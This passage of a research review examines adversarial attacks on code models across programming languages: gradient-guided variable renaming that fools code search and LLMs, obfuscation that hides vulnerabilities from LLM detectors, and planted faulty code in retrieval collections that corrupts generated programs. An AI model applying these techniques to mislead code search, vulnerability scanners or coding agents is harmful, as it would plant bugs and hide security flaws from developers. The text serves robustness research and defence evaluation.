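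Deception Benchmark, a newer dataset from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, covers many more languages. It contains 14,822 code samples in 16 languages and tests whether AI systems can tell vulnerable code from safe code. Its safe samples look vulnerable but contain an inconspicuous protection, so a model that relies on the dangerous pattern and misses the protection will raise a false alarm. Bernstein and colleagues study a similar mistake. To measure transfer, however, a researcher would need the same sample in at least two languages and would have to compare a model's answers for each pair.

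Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle to repeating the original test. Bernstein and colleagues paid an average of about $150 per experiment, which covered all three models, every combination and ten runs. A new version could use the same ten functions on current models, add random names to the translations and publish the result for each program.

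## Do attacks that rename variables work in every language?

Researchers have made renaming attacks work in many languages, including Python, Java, Go and Rust. They searched for misleading names separately in each language, so the results are evidence that the method transfers. Nobody seems to have tested whether a name that misleads a model in a Python program also misleads it in a Go translation of that program.

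A renaming attack replaces the programmer's names with others that push the model towards a wrong answer. The program behaves as before, provided the attacker changes every occurrence of a name and never gives two variables the same name. The resulting mistakes are oversensitivity errors, the opposite of those in Bernstein and colleagues' experiment.

### Choosing a name with the gradient

An attacker could try names at random, but CodeT5+, a small model that turns code into vectors for search, has about 30,000 tokens that can form part of a name. The attacker can instead use the model's gradient to estimate the effect of every token from a single calculation.

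A neural network represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers learned in training. The gradient gives the rate at which the model's score for the wrong answer would rise as each of those numbers increases. Wang and colleagues estimate the effect of a new name like this:

estimated change = (new vector − old vector) · (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₖ)

Here g₁ to gₖ are the gradients at the k places where the name occurs, and the dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the products. In the vowel-counting function, `total` occurs three times, so k is 3.

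For a toy example, suppose that vectors have only two numbers, x and y, that the name occurs once, and that the score for the wrong answer is xy + x. The current name has the vector (1, 2), which gives a score of 3. The gradient is (y + 1, x), which equals (3, 1) at that vector.

| New name | Vector | Difference | Estimated change | True change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | (1, −1) | 3 − 1 = 2 | 4 − 3 = 1 |
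| B | (1, 3.5) | (0, 1.5) | 0 + 1.5 = 1.5 | 4.5 − 3 = 1.5 |
| C | (0, 2) | (−1, 0) | −3 + 0 = −3 | 0 − 3 = −3 |

The estimate correctly rules out C, but it ranks A above B although B is better. It is a first-order estimate, which treats the score as linear. This is accurate only for small steps, and a new name is usually a large one. Attackers therefore run the model on the most promising candidates, keep the best and often repeat the procedure.

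The same formula can be used to estimate whether a name chosen for Python would also work in Go. If the model splits the name into the same tokens in both languages, the vectors are the same, but the surrounding code differs, and so does the gradient. Suppose the gradient is (3, 2) in Go, compared with (3, 1) in Python. The estimate for A falls to 1 and the estimate for B rises to 3, so a search in Go would choose a different name. A would still do some damage, because its estimate is above zero. How well names transfer depends on how similar the gradients are in the two languages, and no published study seems to have compared them.

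### Early attacks in Java, C#, Python and PHP

The attack that renamed `array` to `ttypes`, by Yefet and colleagues, is called DAMP (Discrete Adversarial Manipulation of Programs). On Java methods that code2vec had named correctly, renaming one variable changed the model's prediction 94% of the time. Random names changed it 66% of the time with the same number of attempts, so much of DAMP's success came from the network's fragility. Forcing a particular wrong prediction was harder. It worked for 90% of methods when the target was `mergeFrom` but only 17% when it was `clear`.

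For C#, Yefet and colleagues attacked two other networks, which had to fill a blank in a program with the right variable. In one example, the correct choice was `DestinationType`. The attack renamed a variable in a different method from `destination` to `scsqbhj`, and the network chose `SourceType` instead. The program still compiles with `SourceType`, so a programmer who accepted it would introduce a bug. Such attacks changed 42% of one network's correct answers and 16% of the other's.

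These figures can't show that Java is more vulnerable than C#. Code2vec predicted one of about 200,000 method names, while the C# networks selected from a handful of variables. The C# networks also had a different design and far fewer parameters. Even those two networks differ from each other by 26 points on the same task.

Jha and Reddy covered more languages with CodeAttack, which doesn't need gradients. It hides each token in turn to find which ones most affect the output, then uses another model, CodeBERT, to generate replacements that would fit. The table shows how often this degraded the summaries of three older models.

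| Model | Python | Java | PHP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5 | 98.5% | 80.8% | 82.8% |
| CodeBERT | 86.6% | 73.7% | 88.3% |
| RoBERTa | 76.1% | 50.1% | 87.5% |

Java was the hardest language to attack for all three models, while the easiest was Python for CodeT5 and PHP for the other two. Attacks on translation between Java and C# had success rates between 89% and 98%. The functions tested differed between languages, so some of the variation may come from the choice of functions.

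CodeAttack changes keywords and operators as well as names, for example replacing `public` with `static`. Three annotators checked a sample of the altered code and judged the syntax correct in 76% of cases for Python, 70% for C# and 60% for Java. A poor summary of a program that doesn't compile is weak evidence that the model is oversensitive to names. The results show that the same procedure degrades output in four languages, but not how much of the degradation comes from renaming.

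*A Black-Box Attack on Code Models via Representation Nearest Neighbor Search* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2023) attacked 18 models across six tasks by replacing variable names in C as well as Java and Python. The attack also ran a new search for names in each case, and all the models were built on CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT or CodeT5, which are now old.

### The same problems in five languages

The August 2026 paper by Wang and colleagues gives the best comparison between languages, because its attack on code search ran on solutions to the same 164 problems in each language. A search model turns the query and each function into vectors and ranks the functions by how similar their vectors are to the query's. The attack looks for names that raise an irrelevant function's similarity.

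In one example, the query was "fastest way to load data" and the function, `write_fits`, saved a table to a file. The attack renamed the function to `load_fast` and gave its variables matching names. The function's similarity to the query rose from 0.26 to 0.68 on CodeT5+, the model used to choose the new names. It also rose from 0.02 to 0.47 on Nomic-embed-code, a model about 60 times larger that wasn't used to choose them.

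The search uses the gradient and also favors names that resemble words in the query. New names must keep the style of the old ones, such as underscores or internal capitals. The attack runs for five rounds and keeps the best version. Wang and colleagues then measured similarity for the finished functions on OASIS and Nomic. The table gives the average gain in similarity and the correlation between gains on CodeT5+ and the other model, all multiplied by 100. The last column counts the searches that failed to raise similarity on CodeT5+.

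| Language | Gain on CodeT5+ | Gain on OASIS | Gain on Nomic | Correlation with OASIS | Correlation with Nomic | Failed searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 27.7 | 12.4 | 26.5 | 61.7 | 62.6 | 530 |
| C++ | 24.4 | 14.5 | 26.1 | 51.4 | 50.4 | 73 |
| Java | 24.1 | 15.4 | 28.1 | 49.6 | 48.1 | 31 |
| JavaScript | 28.6 | 16.2 | 30.8 | 55.4 | 53.1 | 30 |
| Go | 28.0 | 16.9 | 29.8 | 54.0 | 51.3 | 41 |

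The attack works in all five languages. On Nomic, the average gain in similarity ranges from 26.1 points in C++ to 30.8 in JavaScript. For comparison, on CosQA, a set of Python functions and web queries, Nomic's similarity scores average 2 for an irrelevant function and 42 for the correct one. The average gains differ by less than 5 points across languages, while individual gains within each language have a standard deviation of about 10, so the language matters less than the particular function and query.

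In another part of the study, Wang and colleagues attacked Python functions from CosQA and C++ functions from CLARC. Python looked much more vulnerable, with an average gain on Nomic of 39.3 against 24.7 for C++. When both languages used the same 164 problems, the gains were 26.5 and 26.1, so most of the apparent gap between the languages came from the datasets, at least on this model.

The same caution applies to results from actual searches. After the researchers altered a tenth of the irrelevant functions for each CosQA query, the share of searches in which Nomic ranked the correct function first fell from 73.8% to 3.0%. In CLARC it fell from 80.0% to 45.6%. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference partly to CLARC's wider gap in similarity between correct and irrelevant functions. Altering only one function per query, in a shared collection of 500 Python functions, did much less harm,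 and Nomic still placed the correct function in the top five as often as before.

### Why the correlation is higher in Python

An attack's effect on CodeT5+ predicts its effect on the other two models better in Python than in the other languages. Wang and colleagues hypothesize that Python dominates the training data, so different models learn to represent it in similar ways. They did not test this, and their other results offer little support for it. For attacks transferred from CodeT5+ to Nomic, the correlation is 62.3 on the Python functions of CosQA and 62.5 on the C++ functions of CLARC. For attacks transferred to the third model, Voyage-code-3, the correlation is higher for Python, at 64.2 compared with 58.5 for C++.

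Failed searches could explain much of the difference more simply. A failed search leaves the function unchanged, so the gain is exactly zero on every model. Python has 530 such pairs of query and function, compared with 30 to 73 in the other languages. Their gains are far below average on both models, which raises the correlation.

Removing these pairs lowers Python's correlation to about 55.5 with OASIS and 55.6 with Nomic, as estimated from the published averages and standard deviations. The same correction puts JavaScript at about 55.0 and 52.6. Python's lead over JavaScript shrinks from 6 points to less than 1 on OASIS, and from almost 10 points to about 3 on Nomic. It isn't clear why so many searches failed in Python, but three or four very short functions with hardly anything to rename could account for the failures, since each function appears with every query.

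Wang and colleagues say they paired each query with every solution that does not belong to it, which would make 164 × 163 = 26,732 pairs per language, but they report 26,896, which is 164 × 164. The successful and failed searches add up to the larger number in every language, so the pairs that match a query with its own solution were probably included by mistake. They are only 0.6% of the total, too few to change the averages noticeably.

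### Current language models

Most of these results concern small models or models built only for search, but Wang and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.1-Pro. They gave each model a detailed description and a set of functions, and asked it to pick the function that matched. They then replaced two of the irrelevant functions with versions renamed using CodeT5+. The table shows accuracy before and after the replacement.

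| Model | Python | C++ | Java | Rust | TypeScript |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 96% → 81% | 92% → 70% | 94% → 73% | 92% → 78% | 99% → 83% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 95% → 79% | 92% → 72% | 95% → 77% | 95% → 80% | 98% → 82% |

Accuracy fell by 14 to 22 points in every language. Both models' accuracy fell most in C++, but the paper lists only 200 queries for this dataset, so a five-point difference between two languages could be due to two or three queries.

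A version of the attack that didn't use the gradient, and instead chose names close to the words of the query, still caused a little over three-fifths of the average drop. Plainly misleading names therefore caused much of the drop. A programmer looking for a function that loads data might also open one called `load_fast` first, but would probably notice while reading the code that it writes a file. When the names didn't follow the usual style, the attack was less effective and both models recovered most of their accuracy.

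Renaming can affect the code that current models write, as well as how they interpret existing code. *NameTrap* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used renaming to steer coding agents towards insecure code, but only with Python files.

### Defences

Wang and colleagues tried to protect CodeT5+ by training it further on attacked functions, labelled as wrong answers to their queries. Before this training, the attack raised similarity by 39.9 points. Afterwards, similarity for the same attacked functions fell by 22.7 points, but the share of searches with the correct function in the top five also fell, from 88.0% to 42.6%.

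Mixing in ordinary training data solved that problem. The share in the top five was 89.4%, and the old attacks gained only 4.0 points. But rerunning the attack on the retrained model produced new names that gained 34.7 points. The model had learned to resist the particular examples, or ones much like them, but still depended on names almost as much as before.

The reported tests of this defence use only CosQA, so they cover only Python. Even though the defence is weak, the retrained model would be worth testing on attacked Go functions. If training on Python also protected the model in Go, it would have learned something about misleading names that doesn't depend on Python's syntax.

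Yefet and colleagues tested their defences on code2vec, using Java code. The most drastic was to retrain the network with all variable names hidden. Renaming variables then had no effect on its predictions, and it still scored about 90 out of 100 on methods that the original network had named correctly. Code2vec could evidently do most of this task without variable names, but it had not learned to do so reliably from ordinary training.

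### Carrying the same names across

There is some reason to expect a variable name found in one language to work in another. In Wang and colleagues' Python tests, the average gain on Nomic fell from 39.3 to 22.7 without the preference for query words, but only to 35.4 without the gradient. Using query words therefore contributed more than fitting the name to one model, and an English word such as `load` means the same in Python and Go.

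Shen and colleagues got a similar effect by giving a function the names from an unrelated one, without optimising the names against the models. The models' answers often moved towards what the borrowed names suggested. Names had less influence on a task where the models could infer the answer from nearby code.

Names like `scsqbhj` are less likely to work in another language, because they have no obvious meaning and depend on how one network responds to certain characters in context. Yefet and colleagues found no significant evidence that their attacks transferred even between two networks trained on the same C# data. But when Wang and colleagues adapted DAMP to code search, names optimised on OASIS raised similarity by 10.5 points on that model and by 16.2 on Nomic. They say it is unclear why the names transferred. The newer models may share more training data or respond to names more similarly.

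The matching solutions to the 164 problems would allow a direct test. Function names and parameters in Python have clear counterparts in Go, though some local variables may not. A researcher could carry the names found by an attack in Python over to Go, then compare their gain with the gains from a fresh search in Go and from names taken from a different attack. If the fresh search gained 30 points, the carried names 25 and the unrelated names 5, most of the attack would have transferred. This would be evidence about the names that the two programs share rather than the algorithm.

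Using a language model to make the translations would be risky because it might correct the names. The closest evidence comes from *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, in which Guzmán Lorenzo (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 JavaScript programs with wrong names, such as `attraction` for a force that pushes objects apart. The model corrected the wrong names when the code was readable. When it had to reconstruct code scrambled to be hard to read, wrong names remained in all 13 basic runs, even though its comments often described the operation correctly. Asking it to write a fresh implementation instead removed most or all of them.

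The study covered only two programs, and Guzmán Lorenzo designed and scored the tests alone. Still, the same model kept or corrected a misleading name depending on the state of the code and the wording of the request. If a model corrected a name while translating code for a transfer experiment, the attack would appear to have failed in the new language. A simple script that inserts the chosen names after translation would avoid this problem.

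## Does robustness measured in one language predict robustness in another?

Most robustness tests of code models use a single programming language, usually Python, but researchers often present the results as a property of the model. Even Wang and colleagues, who ran their code-search attack in several languages, tested their defence only on Python. A Python score is useful to a Java programmer only if models keep roughly the same ranking when the language changes. In this invented example, two models write code from instructions, with and without typing mistakes in them:

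| Model | Python, clean | Python, with mistakes | Java, clean | Java, with mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 81% | 60% | 36% |
| B | 80% | 64% | 70% | 56% |

In Python, model A loses a tenth of its correct answers because of the mistakes, and model B loses a fifth. In Java, A loses two-fifths and B again loses a fifth. Someone who had seen only the Python results would choose A for a Java project, although B is more accurate and more robust in Java.

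Robustness scores are weaker evidence about learned semantics than the transfer of individual adversarial examples, because a model can score the same in two languages while failing on different problems in each. But if the model's robustness came mainly from a language-independent understanding of programs, its scores should at least be similar across languages.

### ReCode in three more languages

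*ReCode* (2022) is an early Python-only robustness test for models that write code. Each prompt contains a function's name and its docstring, a plain-English description of what the function should do. The test changes the prompt in ways that should leave the task the same. According to *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), *ReCode* used five random versions of each change and counted a problem as solved only if the model's code worked for all five. The models always chose the most likely next token, so their answers didn't vary by chance.

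Rabbi, Ding and Yang (2025), in *A Multi-Language Perspective on the Robustness of LLM Code Generation*, extended the test to Java, C++ and JavaScript, using the same 164 problems in each. They used 29 kinds of change:

| Part of the prompt | Kinds of change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Docstring | 10 | "with" becomes "qith" |
| Function name | 7 | `getPositive` becomes `getPsoitive` |
| Syntax | 6 | a `for` loop becomes a `while` loop |
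| Format | 6 | an empty line follows the docstring |

For the syntax and format changes, the prompt also included roughly the first half of a correct solution. Rabbi and colleagues point out that the changes were random, so they imitate a careless programmer rather than an attacker. Even so, CodeGen-6B wrote a correct JavaScript function when given the name `greatestCommonDivisor`, but when one letter was changed to make it `grewtestCommonDivisor`, the model wrote a function that just returned the second number.

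The six models were two sizes each of InCoder and CodeGen, plus the newer Magicoder and Qwen2.5-Coder. All are open models with at most about 7 billion parameters, far smaller than the frontier models of 2026. To catch more wrong solutions, the researchers translated a test set with over 700 cases per problem, compared with about seven in the existing version. They left out Python because ReCode had already covered it.

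The table shows the share of previously solved problems that the models lost, averaged over all six.

| Changed part | Java | C++ | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docstring | 62% | 49% | 55% |
| Function name | 54% | 40% | 37% |
| Syntax | 38% | 57% | 40% |
| Format | 30% | 42% | 26% |

Averaged over the four kinds of change that Rabbi and colleagues tested, the losses are about 46% in Java, 47% in C++ and 39% in JavaScript, so Java is not the most resilient language overall. Rabbi and colleagues call Java the most resilient and C++ the most fragile, but they also write that Java has the largest drops for the stronger models. Both descriptions have some basis in the averages, because Java suffers most from changes to the description or the function's name, and C++ from changes to the code.

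Rabbi and colleagues suggest that Java and C++ lose more because their compilers reject code with type errors, while JavaScript may still run it. That explanation doesn't fit the syntax results, where Java and JavaScript lose nearly the same share. The C++ prompts may also have had a separate problem, since giving CodeGen-6B half a solution raised its score from 15% to 55% in Java but only from 13% to 20% in C++.

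### Whether the models keep their places

Magicoder and Qwen2.5-Coder solved enough problems for a meaningful comparison. Each cell gives Magicoder's result first and Qwen's second.

| | Java | C++ | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved from the original docstring and name | 63% / 55% | 55% / 57% | 51% / 60% |
| Lost after docstring changes | 33% / 52% | 32% / 34% | 41% / 42% |
| Lost after name changes | 19% / 45% | 19% / 20% | 24% / 33% |
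| Lost after syntax changes | 34% / 29% | 26% / 39% | 29% / 43% |
| Lost after format changes | 9% / 10% | 17% / 19% | 10% / 19% |

Magicoder solves more of the original problems in Java, and Qwen solves more in C++ and JavaScript. The same model leads in each language after docstring and name changes, but this reflects the original scores rather than a difference in robustness. Magicoder loses a smaller share of problems in 11 of the 12 comparisons, so it is more robust by that measure, though several of the gaps are only a point or two.

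The exception is syntax changes in Java, and dead-code insertion alone doesn't seem to explain it. Inserting dead code did by far the most damage, making both models fail 96% of the Java problems they had solved. Some of those prompts may have been impossible to complete correctly, since the published JavaScript example inserts a `while (false)` loop, which Java's compiler rejects as unreachable code. Without the dead-code results, Magicoder loses about 22% in Java and Qwen 16%, compared with 16% and 30% in C++ and 17% and 34% in JavaScript. Choosing a model from these Java results alone would have meant choosing the wrong one for the other two languages.

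Results for the four older models can also be compared with ReCode's Python results, because both studies tested these models with random typos in the docstring. The table gives the share of solved problems that each model no longer solved once the typos were added.

| Model | Python | Java | C++ | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-2B | 52% | 74% | 60% | 67% |
| CodeGen-6B | 55% | 76% | 52% | 61% |
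| InCoder-6B | 59% | 83% | 50% | 53% |
| InCoder-1B | 66% | 100% | 69% | 50% |

The models rank in the same order in Java as in Python, and in exactly the reverse order in JavaScript. This is the most direct comparison with Python in the two studies, but it is a poor one. The Python figures come from a different set of problems, and outside Python these models solved between 4 and 25 of the 164 original problems. InCoder-1B's 100% loss in Java means it went from solving four problems to none.

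### Five chances to fail

Some of the losses might have occurred even with unchanged prompts. Rabbi and colleagues write that they avoided random sampling, but they list a sampling temperature of 0.2 and note that identical prompts can produce different code. If a model solves a problem 90% of the time and its attempts are independent, it will succeed five times in a row only 59% of the time. Comparing that 59% with the 90% success rate for a single attempt at the original would show a loss of about a third, even if all the prompts were identical.

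The results for back-translated docstrings make this explanation plausible. Translating a docstring into another human language and back produces a paraphrase, often the same one all five times. After this change, CodeGen-2B lost less than 3% of its solved problems in ReCode's Python test. In the newer study, the same model lost 39% in Java and JavaScript and 45% in C++. The two studies used different problems, which could explain part of the gap, but running each original prompt five times as well would have shown whether the explanation is right.

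Rabbi and colleagues also report a more lenient score, which requires success on only three of the five versions. By this score, Magicoder's loss after docstring changes falls to 11% in Java and C++ and 6% in JavaScript. JavaScript thus goes from being the model's worst language for these changes under the strict rule to its best. Changing function names no longer has much effect in any of the three languages.

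Some docstring changes also damaged the instructions more than a typing mistake would. For example, inserting synonyms turned "an input list" into "an input stimulation list". Two annotators rated the changed prompts at about 0.95 out of 1 for similarity in meaning to the originals, but a model that fails on wording like this has not necessarily misunderstood any code.

Rabbi and colleagues tested whether the damage could be undone by having Magicoder correct the docstrings before using them. In JavaScript, 11.7% of the problems went from failing to passing and 4.6% went the other way. The figures were 7.4% and 5.8% in Java, and 6.4% and 4.3% in C++. Overall, the correction recovered about a third of the loss in JavaScript but only about a tenth in Java and C++. It worked best on spelling and spacing errors. Paraphrases contain no mistakes to correct, and rewriting them sometimes moved them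 further from the original meaning.

The 164 problems are the same in every language, so the released data could support a closer test of transfer. A researcher could put the same misspelled docstring into the Java and JavaScript prompts and check whether the same problems fail. Shared failures would mainly be evidence about how the model handles instructions, since the docstring is in English in both prompts, so the syntax changes would be a better test of how it handles code.

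### Models trained on one language or several

Training on several languages might make a model less dependent on the conventions of any one of them. *Multi-lingual Evaluation of Code Generation Models* (2022) offers some support, reporting that changing the wording of prompts lowered scores by an average of 7.80% for models trained on several languages and 9.39% for models trained on one.

ReCode's Python results seem to contradict this only because the two models compared had different starting scores. After typing mistakes were added to the docstring, the version of CodeGen-6B with extra Python training fell from 36.1% of problems solved to 24.0%, and the multilingual version fell from 22.1% to 10.0%. Both lost 12 percentage points. The multilingual version looks more fragile only when the loss is measured as a share of the starting score, which gives 55% for it and 34% for the Python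 version. The same problem affects any comparison between languages in which a model has very different starting scores.

### Rewritten code and vulnerability detection

Detecting vulnerabilities is a more direct test than writing code from a description, because the model has to read code. *A Systematic Study of Code Obfuscation Against LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models from the DeepSeek, OpenAI, Qwen and Llama families, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. The study used vulnerable files in C, C++, Python and Solidity, a language for programs that run on blockchains. It compared each original with 12 obfuscated versions, rewritten to be harder to read without changing what the program does.

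A model succeeded if it named the right type of vulnerability, even if it also reported others. Li and colleagues count a "downgrade" (a loss in the table) when a model finds the vulnerability in the original file but misses it in the rewritten one, and an "upgrade" (a gain) when the reverse happens. The table's last two columns are estimates, calculated by dividing the published rates by the average share of vulnerabilities that the models found or missed in the original files.

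| Language | Found in original | Losses, all cases | Gains, all cases | Losses among those found | Gains among those missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solidity | 58% | 10.7% | 8.1% | 18% | 19% |
| C++ | 19% | 9.2% | 6.4% | 48% | 8% |
| C | 15% | 8.4% | 7.1% | 58% | 8% |
| Python | 17% | 7.5% | 6.7% | 44% | 8% |

Solidity has the most losses and the most gains, and Li and colleagues conclude that it is the language most sensitive to obfuscation, perhaps because models have seen less of it in training. They rank Python second, but this is inconsistent with their figures, in which Python has the fewest losses and only the third-highest rate of gains.

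The conclusion about Solidity also depends on how the cases are counted. A model can only lose a vulnerability it had found, and outside Solidity the models missed more than four-fifths of them from the start. Of the vulnerabilities they had found, the models lost 18% in Solidity and between 44% and 58% in the other languages. By that measure Solidity is the most robust of the four, though it still has by far the most gains.

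Differences between the datasets, rather than between the languages, could explain this pattern. The Solidity files average 35 lines and cover nine types of vulnerability, so a model has a fair chance of naming the right one. The C files average 256 lines and cover 119 types. When a model answers correctly on such a file, its margin over the wrong answers may often be so small that any rewriting would change the result. Dataset differences also explained most of the gap between Python and C++ in Wang and colleagues' code-search attack.

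GPT-4o did the rewriting and may have accidentally removed some vulnerabilities. A model that correctly stopped reporting them would still score lower. Such mistakes could also be more common in some languages than in others.

The models rank quite differently across the datasets, even on the original files. O3-mini was the best of the 15 on Solidity, finding 89% of the vulnerabilities, but found only 14% in Python, where GPT-4o led with 27%. Li and colleagues also found that GitHub Copilot running GPT-5 did better than DeepSeek-V3 on Solidity, C and C++ but slightly worse on Python. DeepSeek-V3's Python results were about the same with and without Copilot, so the difference probably came from the models and not the tool. The Copilot comparison used only ten files per language, which the researchers chose because obfuscation affected them strongly.

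### Hardening a model in one language

If robustness carried over between languages, training a model to resist attacks in Python would also give it some protection in Java. The usual method is adversarial training, in which the model learns from attacked programs paired with the correct answers. Ramakrishnan and colleagues tried it in 2020 on networks that predict function names, using two Java and two Python datasets. The table gives results for a network that reads code as a sequence of tokens. Scores run from 0 to 100 and measure how well the words in the predicted name match those in the real one. In each cell, the first score is for unmodified code and the second is for code under the weakest of their four attacks, a single random edit.

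| Dataset | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Java, java-small | 37.8 → 29.5 | 40.7 → 34.8 |
| Java, CodeSearchNet | 32.3 → 23.5 | 37.8 → 34.3 |
| Python, CodeSearchNet | 28.9 → 21.7 | 36.2 → 33.5 |
| Python, py150 | 34.3 → 29.3 | 41.8 → 38.1 |

Adversarial training raised the score under attack by 10.8 points on CodeSearchNet's Java dataset and 11.8 points on its Python dataset. The gain on the other Java dataset was only about 5 points, so the choice of dataset mattered more than the language. Scores on unmodified code also rose by 3 to 8 points, so part of the improvement under attack wasn't due to greater robustness.

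Adding randomly edited programs to the training data worked less well, with gains of 1 to 6 points under attack. *Security of Language Models for Code* (2024) summarises a later comparison that also found that examples chosen to fool the model helped more than random edits.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues trained and attacked each network in the same language. No published experiment seems to have trained a model to resist attacks in one language and then attacked it in another. *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks* (2026) probably comes closest. It trained models on task descriptions with deliberate errors, which generally made them more robust but slightly reduced their overall performance. Preliminary tests on Java and C++ showed "notable performance degradation", and the researchers warn that their findings may not hold across languages. This doesn't show that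 the added robustness was lost, because the models may do worse in those languages even when the descriptions have no errors.

A proper test would attack a model in Java before and after training it to resist attacks in Python. The attack would have to search for new Java examples each time, because Wang and colleagues' retrained model resisted old attacks but not new ones. A second copy of the model should get the same amount of ordinary Python training, to separate robustness from general improvement. Even if the copy trained to resist attacks did much better in Java than the second copy, it might only have learned to ignore names, which doesn't require understanding what the program computes.

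### What a robustness claim has to state

A claim about robustness should name the languages, attack and task tested and, where possible, rest on the same problems in each language. In Java, Magicoder was more robust than Qwen to altered names but less robust to altered syntax, and neither result measures how well the two models would find vulnerabilities. Tests with random typing mistakes don't show that a model would withstand an attacker who searches for the most damaging change.

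The exact model version matters because training can change robustness. But *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents*, from August 2026, found that even newer systems, in this case coding agents, are still sensitive to how the surrounding code is structured.

Readers also need each language's accuracy on unattacked programs, and the drop in both percentage points and relative terms. Problems with the test can also make a model look fragile. In *SoK* (2025), Qwen3 did much worse at translating altered programs from Python to Java than from Java to Python, largely because its Java code didn't fit the format that the tests required.

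Finally, a claim should give both the average and the worst case. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) proposes a strict measure for models that predict a program's output:

strict robustness = programs with a correct prediction on all n inputs / all programs

Two languages could have the same average accuracy but very different strict robustness, which is the share of programs on which a model gets every input right. Suppose a model is right on 90% of inputs, with ten inputs per program. Its strict robustness is 90% if all its errors fall on a tenth of the programs, but zero if it makes one error on every program. To compare strict robustness across languages, the number of inputs per program must be the same in both, because each additional input gives the model another chance to fail.

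## Can misleading code in one language spoil output in another?

Misleading code in one language can make a model write faulty code in another. Researchers have observed this when models wrote code using retrieved examples and when they translated programs. In both cases, the model reads one language and writes the other within a single task, unlike in tests of adversarial example transfer.

### Retrieved code

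Coding tools often search a collection of code for parts relevant to the user's request and add them to the model's prompt. Someone who plants faulty code in the collection can therefore influence what the model writes. In *Across Programming Language Silos*, Zhu, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested whether this also works across languages, for example when the user wants a JavaScript function and the search returns Python code for the same problem.

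The dataset contained 13,910 tasks, about a thousand in each of 13 languages, all with solutions that had passed their tests. For each task, a search model retrieved three solutions in a chosen source language. Three models with about 7 billion parameters each (CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder) then wrote an answer in the target language.

The researchers corrupted the retrieved Python and Java code in four ways. Logic edits reversed a condition, for example by changing `==` to `!=` or `and` to `or`. Control-flow edits changed the branches, for example by deleting an else-if. Syntax edits introduced errors such as random capital letters but left the intention clear. Word edits replaced names and text constants and deleted keywords. The table shows the average share of tasks that the three models solved. "Other languages" means the twelve languages other than the one the retrieved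 code is written in.

| Retrieved code | Python code, Python tasks | Python code, other languages | Java code, Java tasks | Java code, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 58% | 60% | 57% |
| Sound | 95% | 66% | 99% | 74% |
| Logic edits | 36% | 45% | 36% | 47% |
| Control-flow edits | 34% | 59% | 58% | 57% |
| Syntax edits | 48% | 61% | 53% | 61% |
| Word edits | 39% | 47% | 40% | 47% |
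| Average of the four edits | 39% | 53% | 47% | 53% |

Zhu and colleagues compare the models' results with corrupted code and with sound code. When given corrupted rather than sound Python, the models lost 59% of their correct answers in Python and between 16% and 23% in the other languages. Part of this loss comes from no longer having a useful example. In the other languages, the models solved 66% of the tasks with sound Python code, 58% with no retrieved code, and 53% with corrupted Python code. So about 8 of the 13 points lost come from the missing example, and only the remaining 4 or 5 from harm done by the corrupted code.

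Logic edits did much more damage than average. With logic-edited Python code, the models scored 12 points lower in other languages than with no Python code. Syntax edits also made the code look wrong, but the models did slightly better with that code than without any. If the two kinds of edit were about equally heavy, which the paper doesn't establish, then messy code alone can't explain the damage from logic edits, and what the retrieved code computed must have mattered too.

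An error in one language can therefore affect the code a model writes in another. But the experiment can't show which internal representation carried the effect. `!=` means "not equal" in Python, Java and JavaScript, so a model could simply copy the reversed operator. Changing `and` to `or` is a better test because the model has to write `||` in Java, but the published results combine both kinds of edit. They also record only whether the new program passed its tests, so a researcher would have to inspect the outputs to tell whether a failed program contains the planted error or a different one.

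### Why the damage is smaller across languages

Zhu and colleagues suggest that a model resists corrupted code in another language because it relies more on its own knowledge. A simpler explanation is that code in another language has less influence, good or bad. Compared with no retrieved code, sound Python code raised the models' score by 36 points on Python tasks and 8 points on tasks in other languages, while corrupted Python code lowered it by 20 and 4 points. The damage is about half the benefit in both cases, so the models don't seem especially good at rejecting errors from another language. When the languages match, the retrieved solution is often the answer itself, and the model only has to copy it.

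Bad examples hurt the performance of Phi-1 and Phi-1.5, two small models trained mainly on Python, much more. Without retrieved code, they solved 21% of the tasks in languages other than Java. This fell to 9% with Java code whose logic had been edited, and to 8% when the syntax had been edited instead. For these models, unlike the multilingual ones, broken syntax did as much harm as broken logic.

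The multilingual models' largest relative losses were from Java to Scala (37%) and from Java to JavaScript and Swift (both 36%). Given corrupted Java code, the models solved 45% of Scala tasks, compared with 58% with no example. On Ruby tasks, however, they did slightly better with corrupted Java than with no example. Similarity between the languages doesn't explain the pattern well. Scala was designed to work with Java, but C# also closely resembles Java, and the loss from Java to C# was only 21%.

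Sound Java code improved the models' output in other languages by 16 points, about twice the 8-point gain from sound Python code. The gap remained when the researchers removed all comments from the code. It also appeared in a smaller test on 164 problems in five languages, where they skipped the search and put a correct solution in the prompt. The result surprised them because both languages are common in training data.

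Java may have helped most because its functions always state the types of their inputs and results. C#, C++ and Go, the next most helpful languages, also do this. But Perl, which usually doesn't, was more helpful than Kotlin or Scala, and the Python example printed in the paper also states its types.

Zhu and colleagues also conclude that attacks on Java code do more damage than attacks on Python code. But in the table, models given corrupted examples solved 53% of the tasks in other languages whether the examples were in Java or Python. The drop was larger for Java only because sound Java examples had helped more than sound Python ones.

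The paper also reports 3,520 cases in which a multilingual model succeeded with corrupted code after failing with both sound code and no code. Most involved syntax edits. Zhu and colleagues think broken syntax may make a model focus on the logic. But four corrupted versions also give a model four more chances to solve a task, and some of those attempts would probably succeed by luck.

### Translation

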